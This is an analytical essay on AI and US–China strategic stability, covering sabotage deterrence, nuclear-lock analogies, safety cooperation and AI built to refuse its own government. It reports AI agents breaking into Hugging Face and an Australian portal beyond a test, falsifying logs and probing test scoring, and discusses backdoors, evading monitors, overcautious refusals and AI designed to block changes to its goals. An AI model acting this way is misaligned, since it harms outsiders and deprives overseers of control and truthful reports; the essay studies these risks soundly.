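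A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, citing the journalist Robert Wright, raised a simpler objection. If the AI forecasts of the time were right, a rational adversary should already have started sabotaging American projects, but nobody could point to such a campaign. Foreign governments may not have shared the forecasts, or may have expected espionage to serve them better. Covert sabotage might also have gone unnoticed. But if states do not feel the incentive that MAIM attributes to them, its advocates would be introducing a threat where none existed.

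To reach a recommendation, Delaney compares three futures. MAIM might escalate into nuclear war. It might succeed, and the United States and China would slow down and share the future. Or China might do nothing while the United States races ahead and, if it solves alignment, dominates the future. How good each path looks depends on the risk of war, the chance of solving alignment with and without extra time, and how much one values a shared future against an American one.

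The case for MAIM depends partly on how likely alignment is to succeed in a race, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an impartial observer values a future with aligned AI at 100, whether the two countries share it or the United States runs it, and values nuclear war or a failure of alignment at zero. If alignment has a 50 per cent chance of success in a race and an 80 per cent chance after a slowdown, the observer should prefer MAIM as long as it carries less than a 37.5 per cent risk of nuclear war. If better research raised the chance of success in a race to 75 per cent, the observer should accept no more than about a 6 per cent risk.

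If China's government considers a future run by Washington worthless, a race is worthless to it however likely the United States is to align its AI. Progress on alignment could therefore persuade a neutral observer to oppose sabotage without giving Beijing any reason to refrain.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The RAND commentators' central objection is that the threat of sabotage gives X no reason to halt its AI programme. X loses the programme if it halts, and also if it carries on and Y's sabotage succeeds. If it carries on and Y was bluffing, or the sabotage fails, X wins the race. On those terms X should always carry on. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) likewise argued that an attack would not hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

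Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Y can make its threats conditional on X using the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and X may then choose safer ones. X would also have to divert money from research to protection. They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences if it foresaw the full response.

The answer works if X can keep a valuable AI programme that stops short of recursion, because X then loses less by halting the dangerous part than by having the whole programme attacked. It works less well if X believes that recursion is what wins the race. X would then hold back mainly because sabotage might escalate into something worse than the loss of a programme. So MAIM deters a determined state partly through the risk of war, though its advocates recommend it as a way to keep that risk down.

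X could also threaten Y in return. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering sabotage would have to weigh that threat, and might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American threat to support their own argument. Generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid, which suggests that a vague threat can deter. If so, a vague threat might also protect American data centres from sabotage.

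Y could keep to the lower rungs of the ladder, where retaliation is less likely. Cyberattacks are already common between states, as Delaney notes, whereas a missile strike on a civilian data centre would be far outside accepted conduct. But mild sabotage may not do enough, because X can rebuild damaged facilities and move its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think X is more vulnerable than this suggests, at least for now. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to conceal or bury, most laboratories have lax security, and fixing this would take time that X could otherwise use to compete.

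Some of the RAND critics have since proposed the opposite approach. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make AI development resilient, so that there is less to gain from conflict and American progress can continue. Their model is the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would add mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, because Y cannot credibly threaten to stop a project that can ride out an attack.

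### Whether Y could see the danger in time

Abecassis notes in a critique, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), that attacks on data centres were proposed before MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for a moratorium on advanced AI whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Any such policy assumes that states can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so Y would see X cross the line too late to respond.

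Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, though they do not name the projections. They add that states could set earlier red lines if that proved too short. But the earlier the line, the more X's forbidden activity resembles ordinary AI research and the more often Y will raise a false alarm.

Jason Ross Arnold's critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is mainly about false alarms. He expects states to watch chips, computing power and data centres, which may be poor guides to progress. Progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which a foreign intelligence service can miss. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far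 less than American developers spent on comparable systems.

Arnold describes how the United States could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a breakthrough and do nothing. Spreading development over many laboratories would make both errors more likely. So would deception, since a state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to look less advanced than it is.

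Spying could itself raise tensions. A spy who learns how close X is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so X cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side suspects the other is about to attack and decides to strike first.

An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, West Point, compares the problem with the early nuclear age. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air with paper filters. Even with this evidence, some senior American officials did not believe the Soviets had tested a bomb. A recursion would leave no fallout, and governments might recognise a superintelligence only gradually.

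Hendrycks and Khoja argue that in any race to superintelligence, poor visibility and surprise breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks, with or without MAIM. They say its rules would help by encouraging transparency and giving states intermediate steps to take before war. This answers Arnold if governments would sabotage one another anyway, because intermediate steps and a clear red line would then be improvements. But if governments would otherwise watch nervously and do nothing, a doctrine of sabotage gives them a plan of attack that an analyst's mistake could set in motion.

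### Whether a rival's alignment counts for anything

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, supports states aligning their own AI. Its strategy includes clear rules and standards to keep AI agents within the spirit of the law, and X has an obvious interest in preventing accidents at home. But the proposal offers X no extra tolerance from its rivals in return. If X begins a recursion, it crosses the red line even if its AI is well aligned.

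Alignment matters more in the slow, shared development that the normative claim recommends. Under those conditions nobody is about to gain a monopoly, so Y can welcome X's progress at preventing accidents without fearing that it brings defeat closer. Delaney recommends alignment research regardless of one's view of MAIM, because it would shorten any pause needed for safety.

He also mentions a form of alignment that might reduce Y's incentive to attack. The United States could add two rules to its *model specification*, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave: the system must not help overthrow foreign governments, and it must block attempts to build a successor without the first rule. Such a system would not always obey its principal. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits, and Beijing would need some way to check that the rules were real.

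Y might even target the alignment of X's AI. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own models with sensitive military work. If commanders only let an AI do what they trust it to do, Y could deprive X of much of the AI's benefit by creating doubt, without a physical attack.

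But sabotage could also endanger Y. The Modern War Institute essay warns that corrupted data and false signals could damage the safeguards that keep a superintelligence aligned, and that its owner might then lose control of it. The essay mainly considers AI tied to nuclear forces, and suggests that nuclear powers might one day agree to rule out some kinds of interference. The danger to Y arises when its sabotage damages X's project without shutting it down, because the system X keeps running might become the uncontrolled one that both governments feared.

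## The view that states should want their rivals' AI to be controllable

Sabotage might leave Y facing an uncontrolled AI, so Y has a reason to hope that X's engineers succeed in controlling X's AI. X will probably build powerful AI whatever Y wants, and Y may then be safer if X's government can steer the system, recall it and switch it off. Y might even help X control it, as the United States once helped the Soviet Union put locks on its nuclear weapons.

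### What Y can do when X is in control

X's government has ports, power stations and trade to lose, and Y can threaten them. But a threat works only if X can do what Y demands. Suppose X's AI agents have broken into Y's electricity grid, and Y warns X to withdraw them or lose a port. If X controls the agents, it can decide whether what they are gaining is worth losing the port. If X doesn't control them, the threat fails even when X wants to comply, and Y may not know what would deter the agents themselves.

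Bargaining also requires control. X can offer to keep its agents out of Y's hospitals in exchange for a concession, and Y can watch whether the intrusions stop. An uncontrolled AI might conceivably bargain for itself, but Y would not know what it wanted or whether other copies of it would honour the deal.

Ceasefires are even harder. Suppose X has 500 agents inside Y's networks when the two agree to stop fighting. X orders all of them to stop, but only 480 do. Y sees 20 attacks continue and cannot tell whether those agents disobeyed X or X is cheating. Naval mines pose a cruder form of this problem because they can keep sinking ships after a war ends. A Hague Convention of 1907 forbade states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. States that expected to fight one another accepted this rule because drifting mines threaten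 everyone's ships.

Control also makes it easier to hold X responsible. Suppose that in a given year there is a 2 per cent chance that X orders an intrusion into Y's networks, and an 18 per cent chance that X's badly controlled AI commits one by accident. If Y discovers an intrusion, there is only a 10 per cent chance that X ordered it, and X can plausibly blame its software. If better control cuts the chance of an accident to 0.5 per cent, the chance that X ordered the intrusion rises to 80 per cent. X can no longer plausibly blame its software, which should make it more cautious. But Y will also be more inclined to treat a real accident as an attack.

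The argument so far compares a controllable AI with an uncontrolled one of the same power. But Y might prefer that X distrust its AI and keep it away from dangerous work, as the cautious admirals did with theirs. Whether Y should want X's AI to be controllable therefore depends on what X would do without reliable control. The US Department of War's memorandum, which ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, suggests that at least one government would go ahead anyway. With such a rival, Y has less to gain from the failure of X's alignment research, because X would use the system either way.

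### AI agents that broke into other people's systems

Events in 2026 provided some evidence for the worry about accidents. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that there were nearly 700 of them and that they falsified logs to conceal what they had done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. METR judged that the attackers were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI had not ordered this, so it was a failure of intent alignment in Christiano's sense.

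Hugging Face is an American company, but a later case crossed a border. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Apparently, no official in Washington had decided that it should.

Australia is an American ally and could readily accept that nobody had meant to attack it, but China might not. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. Something similar happened at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

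X can explain an accident only if it knows about it. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington might have spent a week denying the accusation in good faith, even though it was true.

OpenAI moved to contain the Hugging Face agents once it had traced them, so the cases are far from showing an AI that its owner cannot stop. They are better evidence that accidents can harm outsiders than that a state could lose control of its AI for good.

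### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known case of one nuclear power helping a rival control its weapons concerns the *permissive action link*, or PAL. In 1960, members of the US Congress who toured NATO air bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, in some places with a single American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with them. Engineers at the American weapons laboratories developed the PAL, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code from the proper authority. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

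Commanders had reason to dislike the locks, because a code that arrived late or not at all could prevent an authorised launch. A nuclear deterrent must always work when the president orders its use, even if an enemy attack has cut the telephone lines, and must never work at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these requirements the *always/never dilemma*. Each extra lock makes unauthorised use harder but adds a way for an authorised launch to fail. The US Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles for decades, partly because a submarine might be out of contact when the order came.

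A state may have a lock and not use it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the unlocking code in the silos to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the missiles had locks that provided no protection. X could likewise build an excellent off switch for its AI, then disable the switch in a crisis for fear that the enemy would find a way to use it.

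Threats against X's leadership push X towards "always". The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike destroyed its leaders. Similarly, if Y jammed the links between X's AI agents and their operators, X would want agents that could fight on without instructions. If Y wants X's AI to stay controllable, it should leave X's means of control alone, even during a war. That is hard to reconcile with the sabotage strategies in the previous section, some of which work by making X doubt its own systems.

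### What Washington shared and what it kept back

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. The United States acted out of self-interest, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as one launched on orders from Moscow.

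Later administrations were less willing. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share PALs with China in the early 1990s because it feared China would learn too much about American weapons. The same fear arose over Pakistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer the locks because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was especially vulnerable to terrorists. Washington instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a hidden switch for turning them off.

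The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases of American nuclear safety cooperation to find out why it succeeded with some countries and failed with others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises his finding that the outcome depended on the complexity of the technology and on trust. A simple device needs only an explanation, but a complex one requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which exposes sensitive information and so demands much more trust. PALs became more complex over time. The early ones were little more than combination locks, but engineers built later ones deep into the warhead, so they could not explain the lock without also explaining part of the warhead.

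By this standard, AI alignment methods look more like the later locks. Developers align a model largely through training, so a company that showed a rival exactly how it aligned its best system might also show how it built the system.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Intent alignment restrains X's AI from attacking without orders, but it also makes the system a more dependable weapon. A PAL, by contrast, does not make a bomb more powerful. It had some military value, because it answered objections in Congress to keeping American weapons with allied forces, but the Soviet Union gained little fighting power from learning how one worked.

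Engineers may be able, to some extent, to prevent an AI's unwanted actions without making it better at serving its commanders. A reliable off switch, a rule that an agent must obtain human authorisation before it enters a foreign network, and a separate program that watches the agent and raises an alarm all mainly prevent unwanted action. None of them helps the AI understand what a commander wants. Y should therefore prefer that X improve its off switches rather than its AI's understanding of its commanders. But the difference is one of degree, since X's admirals will give more work to an AI that they know they can stop.

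Unlike a bomb with a PAL, an AI may also try to get around its controls. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs, which a human supervisor would consult. A control mechanism for a very capable AI may have to work against an AI that can study it and write code to defeat it. The mechanism would then be far more complex than an early PAL, and X would have a stronger motive to keep it secret, since anyone who understood it might learn how to break it.

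Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists other differences that critics have raised. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, and experts disagree about its risks. Private companies do much of the research, so the US government does not own the best methods of controlling AI the way it owned the PAL. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

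Hatz also reports that, in a model of a technology race by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. This should worry anyone who wants to help a rival. If Y gave X a better off switch, X might feel safe enough to take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

### Which safety research rivals could share

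Bucknall and colleagues examine which kinds of technical work on AI safety the United States and China could do together. The most important risk they identify for a state is that the joint work might improve its rival's AI relative to its own. The rival could apply the results directly, or benefit from the expertise and computing power it gained access to through the project. Even if neither side gained on the other, the work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. It might also reveal other secrets. For example, a joint study of AI cyberattacks might require a state to describe the weaknesses of its power grid. Finally, a partner could use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a *backdoor*, a secret means of entry, in shared software.

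The worry about capabilities has a basis in how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers treat this as a safety technique, but Bucknall and colleagues say it also improves performance. They add that developers might repurpose safety advances to make a system fit for deployment, which is how better alignment leads to a military gain.

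They assess four areas of research against these risks and judge the areas in the first two rows of the table better suited to cooperation than the others.

| Area | An example of joint work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods for proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival plants a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
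| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident and of what to report | States bend the standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the cluster to build harmful systems or tampers with it |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Techniques that draw out a model's best performance also help a rival improve its own |

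Verification scores well because it mostly confirms claims the parties already know and need not reveal anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory using certified sensors of limited resolution. They suggest developing verification tools openly, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, to make hidden backdoors easier to find.

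Protocols score well because they contain what everyone already understands, which also limits how much they can help. A shared protocol may lead X to make the effort to control its AI if X already knows how, but X will not learn how from it.

The paper comes closest to an equivalent of the PAL in two brief passages. In the first, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share techniques that reliably reduce the risk of an AI copying or improving itself without human approval, provided the techniques reveal nothing sensitive. In the second, on infrastructure, they suggest that rivals could cooperate on testing the systems that monitor and supervise AI, which they think is less risky than testing the models themselves. X might learn from such joint tests whether its alarm works without learning how to build a more capable AI.

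The assessment is a judgement, and the paper does not measure the benefits. It does show that some cooperation outside government is normal. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also ruling out AI in nuclear command and control systems, but the White House's account of the meeting does not include that ban. The agreement might therefore still allow AI to analyse missile warnings or draft strike plans, so long as a person makes the final decision. Neither government gave the other a way to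 check that it was complying.

Even measures that benefit both sides can lapse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official US–Chinese engagement on nuclear security. Experts still met in July 2026, at a centre outside Beijing that the two countries opened together ten years earlier.

On AI, however, the US and Chinese governments moved towards cooperation that autumn. Their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are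 nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, noted that the White House had not specified which incidents the channel would cover, how it would operate or who would run it. The site also reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had listed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents among the subjects of the talks before the summit.

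The channel has a nuclear precedent in the 1971 promise by the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. But a government knows where its warheads are, while in the Hugging Face case even the developer needed days to identify its own agents. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

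Chinese commentary has also treated loss of control as a shared concern. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the agenda for the November AI talks between China and the United States. It said the two sides should agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly to report it, what information to share and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The last item matters most to Y, because without a penalty X could stay silent about an embarrassing accident or report a deliberate attack as an accident.

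The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (2026) reported in November that the next round was due on the 27th. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. He also wanted the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models.

A warning line would let X tell Y about an accident in its AI, but would not make the accident less likely. Sharing test methods could do more, since each government might catch dangerous behaviour before releasing a system. It is also closer to what Washington did with the early PALs. But Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas for rivals to share. Washington also has reason to fear that any method it shares will help China close the gap in AI. Chris McGuire, a former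 National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

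## The view that AI able to refuse its own government could reassure rivals

Better control would stop X's AI from attacking Y by accident, but X's government could still order an attack. Some researchers therefore want to build AI that refuses certain orders, even from the government that owns it. If X had such a system, Y's safety would depend less on the character of X's leaders.

Human officials can already refuse orders, but a leader who meets resistance can look for a more willing officer. Every copy of an AI model would refuse the same order, so X's president could not get around a refusal by asking another copy. These refusals would also cover secret orders that Y never heard about. But X's engineers might remove the refusal from every copy at once by retraining the model, whereas replacing an officer corps takes years.

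### AI that obeys its own country's law

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed *law-following AI*, AI agents that refuse to break the law even when doing so would benefit whoever they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal, traces the idea to the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who dumps chemicals in a river on the boss's orders has still broken the law. This rule keeps the boss from profiting from harm done through other people, and O'Keefe and his co-authors want it to apply to AI subordinates too.

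A law-following AI in state X would indirectly benefit X's rival, Y. If X's constitution requires the legislature to approve a war, the AI would not help X's president start one without a vote, and the debate would give Y some warning. The AI would also refuse to help the president cancel an election, so X's government would stay answerable to people who might not want a war.

What such an AI would refuse to do depends largely on whose reading of the law it accepts. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that CIA interrogators could lawfully waterboard prisoners. An AI that deferred to official legal advice would have gone along with the waterboarding, while one that relied on its own reading would have overruled the Justice Department, and few governments would tolerate that.

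The law may also offer no useful guidance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them with superhuman speed or scale. A law that lets a police officer watch a public street may permit an AI to follow everyone in the country through every street camera, although no legislator intended that.

### AI that obeys treaties

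X's domestic law is mostly a bargain between X's government and its own people, whereas a treaty between X and Y contains promises to Y. In a 2025 working paper, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed *treaty-following AI*. *Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes their definition, which describes agents that generally follow their principals' instructions loyally but refuse to violate a particular treaty their designers have specified. Before acting, the AI would consider whether its goal or next step raised a problem under the treaty. It would then decide whether the step was legal, and refuse if it was not.

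Suppose states X and Y agree to keep AI agents out of each other's hospitals and nuclear command networks. An officer in X orders an agent to break into a network in Y. The agent checks what the network is for, finds that it carries orders to Y's missile crews, and refuses. Y helped write the rule that led the agent to refuse, and can read it.

*Mind The Gap* argues that the proposal has a technical gap because it assumes that an AI can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Evidence is also a problem, because the agent may know only what X's officers tell it about Y's network, and they could call it a commercial network.

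Self-defence makes this problem much worse. The United Nations Charter forbids states to attack one another but lets them defend themselves, and governments that start wars usually claim self-defence. Russia invoked the Charter's article on self-defence when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If X's government told its AI that Y had already attacked, the AI would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to believe its own government.

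### Writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States build on its existing pledges, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China, to respect other countries' sovereignty. It could write this principle into the model specifications of American AI systems, and developers would train the systems to comply. Patell and Guest consider this similar to treaty-following AI, since an AI that follows the Charter would have to respect sovereignty.

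Patell and Guest describe a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, officials might easily get round the rule, but it would still signal that the United States values sovereignty. In the ambitious version, every American AI would always refuse to help destroy another state's independence. They call this a *foreclosure guarantee* because it would take that option away from the government.

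The modest version could matter because Y is also uncertain whether X will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Y sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any state such an advantage, a 50 per cent chance that X will get one if it can, and a 40 per cent chance that X would then use it to destroy Y. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If Y would go to war to avoid any risk above 8 per cent, it attacks. A rule that halves the chance of X using its advantage to destroy Y lowers the overall risk to 5 per cent, so Y does not attack. But if Y were certain that X would gain the advantage, the same rule would only cut the risk from 40 per cent to 20, and Y would still attack.

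One obstacle to the ambitious version is that users can already get AI systems to do things their developers trained them to refuse. Another is that X's AI might help design a new sensor or material that X could then use against Y without further help from the AI. To prevent that, the AI would have to refuse a great deal of ordinary science.

The rule would also have to carry over to later generations of AI. Patell and Guest consider a system that would refuse to help build any successor without the same guarantee, which resembles the second of Delaney's two rules. They warn that this mechanism would deliberately suppress the ability to change an AI's goals, which researchers often regard as necessary for preventing accidents. The same technique could also make a malicious principle permanent.

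### Orders that are lawful at home and frightening abroad

In the table, X is the United States and Y is a nuclear-armed adversary. The three designs would protect Y from different things. The legal answers are simplified, and lawyers would dispute several of them.

| Order from X's government | Does it break X's own law? | Does it break international law? | Does Y fear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the private lives of X's citizens on a mass scale | Often, but with gaps, for example for data the government buys | Probably, because a human rights treaty forbids arbitrary interference with privacy | Little |
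| Shut down Y's power grid with a cyberattack that has every domestic approval | No | Usually, unless X is defending itself against an armed attack | Greatly |
| Launch a surprise nuclear strike on Y | Disputed, because the president can order a launch alone but Congress has the power to declare war | Yes | More than anything else |
| Secretly spread false stories to swing Y's election | No, if the president approves it and informs Congress | Disputed, because the rule against intervention covers only coercion | Yes |
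| Track Y's missile submarines on the high seas | No | No | Greatly, because Y relies on them to deter an attack |

The only order that X's own law often forbids is the one Y fears least. American law on covert action, for example, forbids operations intended to influence politics or public opinion in the United States, but has no equivalent rule for foreign countries. It also forbids the president to authorise a covert action that would violate the constitution or a statute, but does not mention international law.

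Y might still have some reason to care about surveillance inside X, because a government that can watch all its critics can go to war with less opposition at home. But this danger is slower and less direct than losing a power grid.

A treaty-following AI built around the UN Charter would protect Y better, since it should refuse the unprovoked nuclear strike and usually the attack on the grid. A specification that required respect for sovereignty might also rule out interfering in Y's election. None of the three designs would stop X from tracking Y's submarines unless X and Y agreed on a rule against it.

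### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026 the US government fought one of its own AI suppliers over two limits that went beyond what the law required. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side contested.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

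In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In his January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended a similar requirement to all the department's AI contracts and told commanders to worry less about imperfect alignment. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

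Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called his concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin said that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

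Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Congress had defined a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

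The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not met the statute's requirements for the designation.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one, on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on what the company does, not why. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the department believed its contract permitted. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's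 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

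### A limit in a contract and a limit in the model

The two prohibitions were terms of a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department was using Claude. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not access, alter or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic could at most have complained or gone to court, and only if it found out. A contract like this would give Y almost no protection, because Y is not a party to it and X can break it in secret.

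A limit that developers train into a model takes effect when someone gives the order. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. The refusals may have come from Claude's training or from separate safeguards that can intervene while the commercial version is running. Either way, nobody had intended them for a lawful government user with a legitimate purpose.

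The appeals court's majority gave weight to such built-in limits, relying on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company does not want it to perform. This is compatible with what Lin found. The two disputed limits existed only on paper, but Anthropic could have trained them into its next model. The department would have had a chance to notice, since it and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

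Anthropic has also published a model specification for Claude, which it calls a constitution. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This rule could reassure people in X who fear a coup. It is less clear whether it would protect Y, since a war that X's legislature had approved might not count as an illegitimate seizure of power. The constitution covers Claude's general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so it does not settle what a military version would refuse.

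### What a rival could learn from the dispute

The US government fought hard against two limits, one of which protected only Americans, so it seems unlikely to accept a limit meant to protect China. The second of the two limits, a prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare, would have given a foreign enemy some protection, but Amodei defended it by arguing that the technology was not yet reliable. That reason would weaken as the models improved.

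A government that dislikes a refusal can also buy a different AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer also argued to the appeals court that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs. So even if Anthropic won every case, the courts would be protecting its right to sell an AI with limits, not requiring the armed forces to use one.

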